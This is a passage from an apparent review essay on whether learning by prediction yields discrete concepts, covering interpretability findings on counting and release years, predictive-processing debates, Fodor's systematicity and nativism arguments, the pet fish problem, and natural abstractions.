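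cos(2(k − i) − 10), with angles in degrees

This is highest when k − i = 5, so the head responds most strongly when five characters are left, whatever the line width. If the model stored i and k as single numbers, their product would grow with both and not peak near the end of the line.

Claude's attention heads make a similar turn in more dimensions. One head's output is nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17, but the combined output of several heads with different offsets can differ clearly between the two cases. Later layers represent the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't, which lets the model reach a yes-or-no decision from a graded representation.

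Character counts are whole numbers, but Gurnee and colleagues' probes had a typical error of 5 characters, five times the distance between neighbouring counts. For weekdays, the scatter that remained after correcting for context was only about a quarter of the distance between neighbouring days. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large enough to explain why the activations for counts fill a curve while those for weekdays leave gaps.

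### Tests on continuous concepts

The three cases probably differ because later layers need different information in each. A model rarely needs a value between Monday and Tuesday if it represents the hour elsewhere, but it needs a precise character count because a few characters can decide whether a word fits on a line. Numbers grow gradually, but the way people write them can change abruptly. This fits the earlier argument that a model merges cases only when the difference between them matters little for prediction. However, the studies used different models, layers and measurements, so they can't confirm the explanation.

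A better comparison would apply the weekday tests to a quantity that varies continuously. Wurgaft and colleagues come close with a small network trained to predict video frames of a car in a valley. The car's position is continuous, and so are the activations that represent it. When the team steered the activations along the fitted curve, the car in the predicted frames moved smoothly uphill. When they steered along a straight line, the car blurred and then jumped. The frames are better evidence than the "output" probabilities for position, because the team calculated those probabilities from the same activations it steered.

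The release years of songs, films and books are a promising candidate in language models. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) fitted a curve for the years 1950 to 2020 to activations from Llama 2 7B. The inputs were only the names of works and their creators, such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody", so they rarely contained a date. Adding the vector for a chosen year made the model more likely to answer with a year close to it. The effect was strongest around layers 8 and 14, disappeared by layer 20, and varied considerably with the chosen year. A follow-up experiment could move between years in small, equal steps at an early layer and check whether later activations change evenly or jump, for instance at the start of a decade.

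Gupta and colleagues suggest testing colour in future work. Colour names would bring back the problem of discrete tokens, and numerical colour codes could introduce jumps like the one at 10. Experimenters can avoid both problems by showing evenly spaced shades from blue to green to a model that accepts images. They could check whether the activations fill the space between those for blue and green, then steer through that space at an early layer and measure the response in later ones. They would also need an output other than a colour name, such as a choice between two similar shades.

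If the response jumped, the experimenters could repeat the test with models trained mainly on different languages. Russian, for example, has separate basic words for light and dark blue. If the position of the jump changed with the vocabulary, the jump would come from the words. Otherwise it would need another explanation, such as how the model processes images.

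## Can prediction yield stable concepts? The philosophical objections

Experiments can show which categories a network has learned, but some philosophers doubt that learning by prediction could ever produce concepts in Shea's stricter sense, elements that a thinker can recombine in deliberate thought. They mainly object to predictive processing, a theory of the brain that explains perception, action and thought as ways of reducing prediction error.

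### Predictive processing as a theory of thought

On this theory, the brain is a hierarchy of levels. Each level predicts the activity of the level below and receives the errors in its predictions. In vision, low levels represent edges and brightness, while higher ones represent objects and whole scenes.

How far an error moves an estimate depends on precision, which measures how reliable a signal is:

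new estimate = old estimate + [input precision / (input precision + old precision)] · error

Suppose the old estimate is 10 and the input is 14, so the error is 4. If the old estimate is three times as precise as the input, the new estimate is 11. If the input is three times as precise, the new estimate is 13.

Many supporters of predictive processing hold that perception and thought differ only in degree. They place beliefs and concepts at the higher levels of the hierarchy, further from the senses, and explain thinking about absent things as running the hierarchy with little influence from sensory input. In 2018 the philosopher Daniel Williams argued that this view can't account for the generality or the compositionality of thought. Rappe answers both objections in *Predictive minds can think* (2022).

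### Thinking about electrons

Williams's argument from generality has three premises:

1. People can think about things of any size, duration or degree of abstraction, and can combine them in a single thought.
2. Beliefs belong to the higher levels of the hierarchy.
3. Higher levels represent things that are larger and change more slowly.

If beliefs belong to the higher levels, and those levels represent only large and slow things, nobody should have beliefs about tiny or fleeting ones. But physicists have beliefs about electrons, and people with delusional parasitosis wrongly believe that tiny parasites infest them. Supporters could give up the idea that concepts have a place in the hierarchy, but then they could no longer treat thought as the upper part of perception. Or they could say where concepts belong, but Williams sees no principle that would assign thoughts about electrons to one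 level and thoughts about a football team's defence to another.

Rappe replies that the size of a thing doesn't fix the level at which the brain represents it. A low level may represent a moving speck while a higher level represents it as part of a scene. All levels update at the same time, so the higher representation can change as quickly as the lower one. Concepts only have to be further from the senses than the perceptions they draw on; they don't need a level of their own.

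Rappe takes a positive account of concepts from the philosopher Christian Michel, who describes them as flexible representations that leave out whatever detail the current prediction doesn't need. To avoid stepping on a cat, you need to know its rough shape and size and have some idea of how cats move, but you don't need to know the colour of its eyes. The brain may assemble such a "thin" concept for a single occasion, and if the concept proves useful again, repeated use can make it richer and more stable. Even an established concept contributes different details in different contexts, so it would pass the test of identity only approximately.

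This reply deals well with electrons and parasites, but abstract things are harder to account for. The number three has no size and causes no sensations, so it's less obvious why a system that predicts sensations would represent it. But a variable can improve predictions without being a cause. If you know a box holds three coins and see someone take out two, you can predict that one remains.

Williams also objects that levels far apart can influence each other only through the levels between them, whereas a single thought can connect a virus with the fall of a government. Indirect influence is enough if the levels in between can carry the necessary information, but they may not be able to if each one represents only things of its own scale.

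These difficulties hardly apply to transformers. Language models are not designed so that later layers represent larger or slower-changing things. The residual stream lets a late layer use what an early layer contributed, and attention lets one position in the text draw directly on any earlier position. The argument from generality therefore counts against one proposed architecture, not against learning from prediction error.

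### Facts, objects and relations

Williams's argument from compositionality also has three premises:

1. Some human thought has at least the expressive power of first-order logic, which can describe objects, their properties and relations, and can say that something holds of all or some of them.
2. Predictive processing represents the world with graphical models, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities.
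3. Such models have only the expressive power of propositional logic, which treats each fact as an unstructured whole.

Suppose a model has to represent who admires whom among ten people. With one variable for each fact, it needs 10 × 9 = 90 variables, and an eleventh person adds 20 more. "Ann admires Ben" and "Ben admires Ann" are simply two different variables with nothing in common. To represent the rule that people have heard of everyone they admire, the model needs 90 separate links. First-order logic needs one sentence, which also covers anyone who joins the group later:

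for all x and y, if x admires y, then x has heard of y

Rappe mainly replies that compositionality may be a feature of how thought appears to us and not of the process that produces it. We often experience our thoughts as inner speech, which consists of words in a row. But experience is a poor guide to the underlying process. In studies of choice blindness, people shown reversed versions of their questionnaire answers often defend the reversed answers as their own.

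The reply relies on a distinction between two kinds of compositionality. A sentence is concatenative because its parts, the words, follow one another in time or space. A musical tone can be compositional without such parts. It may be the sum of several pure waves that all sound for its whole length, and a mathematical procedure called Fourier analysis can still recover each wave. Rappe calls this functional compositionality and suggests that thought has only this kind.

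In Rappe's sketch, the brain has one predictive hierarchy for perception and concepts and another for language, with sideways links between them. In the sentence "A cat is on the mat", "cat" and "mat" link to representations of the two objects, and "on" links to a representation of how they are arranged. The language hierarchy can supply words such as "a" and "the" from its own expectations about grammar. Each hierarchy corrects its own errors and also responds to mismatches with the other, until the sentence fits the thought well enough. Williams had considered a similar solution, in which thought gets its structure from public language, but in his view it would still require an explanation of how that structure gets into the brain. Rappe answers that language is itself one of the brain's predictive systems.

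The distinction between the two kinds of compositionality shows that a concept doesn't need its own place in a thought. An activation that is the sum of several feature directions is compositional in much the same way as the musical tone. But the distinction doesn't answer the objection about expressive power. Someone who accepts the rule about admiration can apply it to a person they have just met. The underlying process has to make that possible, however thought appears to the thinker.

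Rappe offers only first steps here. Words such as "few" and "many" might express rough estimates learned in perception, and the brain might represent "not" by suppressing the corresponding positive thought. Some brain imaging evidence fits this account of negation. However, suppression alone doesn't distinguish denying that the cat is on the mat from not thinking about it at all. It also doesn't explain how the brain distinguishes "not every dog barks" from "no dog barks", which contain the same concepts in a different structure.

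The premise about human thought applies to any proposed model of it, including an artificial network. The premise about graphical models does not apply to transformers, because they don't need a separate variable for each fact. In a transformer, each position produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. Attention compares one position's query q with another's key k and uses the result to decide how much of the other's value to pass on:

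weight = e^(q·k/√d) / (sum of the same quantity over all available positions)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Suppose an earlier layer has marked which name is the object of "admires", and a later position has to find out who is admired. If q·k/√d is 4 for the object's key and 0 for the other name's, and we ignore the other words, the weights are 0.98 and 0.02. The same attention weights can retrieve Ben from "Ann admires Ben" and Ann from "Ben admires Ann", and they would work for a new name too.

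This gives the network a way to combine a relation with whichever objects the text mentions. It doesn't by itself give the network a way to represent "all" and "some", and a network with a fixed number of layers can perform only a limited number of steps in one pass. Whether training on prediction leads a network to use this ability is an empirical question.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn raised a similar objection to neural networks in 1988. They pointed out that human thought is productive, meaning we can form an unlimited number of new thoughts from familiar parts. It is also systematic, since anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Both features are easy to explain if the mind contains symbols and rules for combining them.

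They concluded that nothing guarantees that a network without such symbols will be systematic or productive, and that any network with both properties has them only because it implements a symbol system. In that case, they argued, the symbols explain thought and the network is only the hardware that runs them.

Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) review the debate and the experiments that followed in *From Frege to ChatGPT*. (This is Danielle Williams, not the critic of predictive processing.) They report an early reply by the philosopher David Chalmers, who pointed out that the argument would rule out systematicity even in networks that implement symbol systems, because all networks have the features that supposedly prevent it. Yet everyone agrees that a network can implement a symbol system.

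The philosopher Gareth Evans devised a small language that shows how to test for compositionality. It has ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker might memorise the meanings of all 100, while another might learn the 20 words and a rule for combining them. They behave identically until someone introduces a new name in a single sentence. Only the second speaker then understands the other nine sentences with that name.

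In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni used a task called SCAN to apply the same idea to networks. SCAN has about 20,000 instructions, such as "walk left" and "look twice". The training data included "jump" only on its own, and the test asked for combinations such as "jump twice". Recurrent networks that did almost perfectly on randomly chosen test instructions got about 1.2% of the "jump" combinations right.

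Russin and colleagues describe three ways in which researchers have overcome this failure:

- Architecture: one network used separate pathways to choose which word to process next and to translate that word into an action. An unfamiliar combination then became two familiar problems, and accuracy rose to 78.4%. A related network reached 98.8%.
- Practice at generalising: Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on many small tasks, each with a few examples to learn from and a new combination to work out. It was then almost perfect on new tasks of the same sort, with no further changes to its weights, but it failed on new kinds of problem.
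- Next-word prediction: GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, got only 16.7% of a SCAN test right with an ordinary prompt. A later prompting method, which ordered the examples from easy to hard, raised this to 99.7%.

The third result is the most relevant to prediction, because most of GPT-3's training consisted of predicting text. Russin and colleagues suggest that such training also gives networks practice at generalising. Texts often introduce an unfamiliar term and then use it in new combinations, so a network can lower its loss by learning to combine terms it has just encountered. They conclude that the objection that networks can't behave systematically has plausibly been answered.

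People's reasoning, like the models', depends heavily on how a question is worded, so the gap between 16.7% and 99.7% does not necessarily mean that the ability is fragile. A more serious limitation is that these models learn from far more text than any person encounters. The results therefore show that training on prediction can produce systematic behaviour, but not that children acquire it in this way.

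The remaining objection is that a successful network merely implements symbols. This matters a great deal for a theory of the human mind, but it doesn't count against the idea that prediction yields stable concepts. If a network trained on prediction implements symbols, it has acquired the stable, recombinable elements that critics said it would lack. The implementation would probably be approximate, since resemblance still affected the category judgements of the language models that Rodriguez and colleagues tested.

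### Can anyone learn a new basic concept?

Fodor also argued that learning can't produce new basic concepts in any system, whether a brain or a network. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, reconstruct his argument from three versions that he published between 1975 and 2008. Its core is as follows:

1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about it and test them against experience.
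2. To test a hypothesis, a learner has to be able to represent it.
3. A basic concept isn't made of other concepts, so the only hypothesis that expresses its content already uses that concept.

A learner who tests the hypothesis that "dax" means "small or red" must already be able to think of things as small or red. The learner acquires only a belief about the word "dax". If a concept is basic, the learner can't build the hypothesis from simpler concepts, so must have had the concept from the start. Fodor also thought that most concepts expressed by a single word are basic, because attempts to define them had nearly always failed. He therefore concluded that most of them, including "carburetor", are innate.

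Neural networks don't obviously escape this objection. Rule and Piantadosi point out that a network's architecture fixes the possible settings of its weights before training, and that training only selects among them. This resembles the complaint about Smith and colleagues' animal-learning agent, whose designers had supplied its slots and features.

Rule and Piantadosi reply that Fodor expects too much of learning. A system is Turing-universal if it can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Rule and Piantadosi argue that human minds are universal in this sense, partly because people can learn and reason about systems that are. If concepts are computations, such a mind could already express every possible concept with unlimited time and memory, so learning a concept can't mean extending that range.

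However, real minds have limited resources, and learning can help them express more within those limits. Suppose a mind can combine at most five symbols at a time, and a concept requires six basic elements, A to F. The mind can't form that concept directly. But it can first learn to treat ABC as a single unit X and DEF as a single unit Y, a process psychologists call chunking, and then express the concept as XY. With five such units, it could combine 15 basic elements.

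Fodor accepted that practical limits can affect which concepts a mind can use, but he thought them unimportant for theory. That seems the wrong priority if we want to know how people or networks come to have concepts, because a system may be able to represent a concept without ever coming to do so.

Chunking also applies better to artificial networks than the argument from universal computation does, because a fixed-size network that runs through its layers once isn't Turing-universal. Before training, Saxe and colleagues' network was already capable of representing the distinction between animals and plants, since some setting of its weights would do so. But the distinction had almost no effect on the network's predictions until its weights changed.

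Rule and Piantadosi also question whether concepts are ever basic in Fodor's sense. They suggest that concepts may have parts that are not themselves concepts, and that possessing a concept may be a matter of degree. Both suggestions fit neural networks well. A direction in activation space consists of many numbers that mean little individually, and gradient descent adjusts them without using an explicit hypothesis such as "this is a dog".

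In the 2008 version, Fodor himself suggested how someone might acquire a concept without learning it. The person first learns a prototype, a summary of what typical members are like. A brain process that involves no reasoning then takes the person from the prototype to the concept, perhaps because the prototype lies close enough to an attractor. This sounds much like a network whose activations settle into a basin. But Fodor didn't equate the prototype with the concept, because prototypes don't combine the way concepts do.

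### The pet fish

The standard example of this problem is the pet fish. A typical pet is a dog or a cat, and a typical fish might be a trout or a cod. A typical pet fish is a goldfish, which is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish.

Simple rules for combining graded concepts wrongly make a goldfish a poor example of a pet fish. Suppose a goldfish scores 0.3 as an example of a pet and 0.4 as a fish. A common rule for "and" takes the lower score, so the goldfish scores only 0.3 as a pet fish. Multiplying the scores gives 0.12, which is even worse.

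One possible solution is to treat typicality as a probability, so that a goldfish is typical of pet fish if a large share of pet fish are goldfish. But this share doesn't follow from the shares for pets and for fish. Imagine two towns that each have 100 pets and 200 fish, including 8 goldfish, all of them pets:

| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Goldfish as a share of pets | 8% | 8% |
| Goldfish as a share of fish | 4% | 4% |
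| Number of pet fish | 10 | 40 |
| Goldfish as a share of pet fish | 80% | 20% |

Someone who knew only how typical a goldfish is as a pet and as a fish couldn't tell the towns apart without also knowing which animals are both pets and fish.

The pet fish example is therefore a good argument against the view that a concept is only a prototype. It is a weaker argument against the view that concepts merely have typical and less typical members. The concepts "pet" and "fish" are enough to determine whether something is a pet fish, because it has to be both. But people have to learn which pet fish are typical, since that is a further fact about the world.

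A network that predicts text can learn that fact from passages about pet fish, without calculating it from two fixed prototypes. That would explain how it handles familiar phrases, but unfamiliar ones are a better test. If a network's concept of membership combines properly, the network should infer that a "pet dax" is both a pet and a dax, even if it hasn't learned what a typical one looks like.

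### Is there anything arbitrarily close to "tree"?

These arguments are all about the learner, but there is also a dispute about whether the categories worth learning are themselves discrete in the world. It arises in discussions of natural abstractions, the idea that different learners will tend to arrive at the same concepts because of how the world is organised.

One side claims that no other natural concept lies arbitrarily close to "tree". A concept like "tree, except for the oak outside my window" is easy to define but not useful, because that oak has roots, bark and leaves like any other. If useful concepts are separated by such gaps, there is good reason for a learner that gets close to one to settle on it exactly.

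The other side answers with colour palettes. Suppose you have to store a picture using only a few colours. The best palette depends on the picture, and changing the picture slightly changes the palette slightly. For example, a picture has three shades of grey, dark (0), medium (0.5) and light (1), and you can store only two. If you choose the two that give the lowest average squared error, the result depends on how common each shade is:

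| Dark | Medium | Light | Best two shades | Medium is grouped with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 and 0.625 | Light |
| 59% | 31% | 10% | 0 and 0.622 | Light |
| 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.375 and 1 | Dark |

The first two palettes are almost identical, and each is the best for its own picture. If concepts are like palettes, natural concepts can be arbitrarily close to each other, and a learner with slightly different experience will form a slightly different concept.

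The palette example works so well partly because the medium shade lies halfway between the others. If the shades were 0, 0.05, 0.95 and 1, the best palette would group the two dark shades together and the two light ones together, unless one of the groups was extremely rare. The stored shades would still shift slightly from picture to picture, but the grouping would stay the same. Gaps in the data can therefore make category membership stable without fixing the exact content of each category.

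Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents partly supports both sides. If two variables both meet its conditions exactly for the same observations, each is a function of the other, so they carry the same information. But variables that meet the conditions only approximately can differ a little. And if the learners observe different things, such as two different pictures, the theorem doesn't guarantee that their variables match.

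The theorem also shows that "discrete" can describe either the set of concepts or the values a single concept takes. Temperature is a natural latent, and there may be no equally good variable that is slightly different from temperature, but temperature itself varies continuously. The set of concepts worth having could therefore be discrete even if many of them are graded.

"Tree" is probably a weaker example of a discrete concept than it seems. Many woody plants fall between trees and shrubs, and defining trees as plants above 5 metres gives almost the same concept as setting the cutoff at 4.9. Defenders of discreteness can reply that neither cutoff is natural and that the natural concept has a vague border. But then the concept is discrete because it is far from other useful concepts, not because a sharp line separates trees from everything else.

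Researchers could test the two views directly by training several networks on the same kinds of objects and gradually changing how common each kind is from one network to the next. If the categories behave like palettes, the grouping of intermediate objects should shift gradually too. If the discrete view is right, the groupings should stay the same over a wide range of frequencies, then change abruptly if they change at all.
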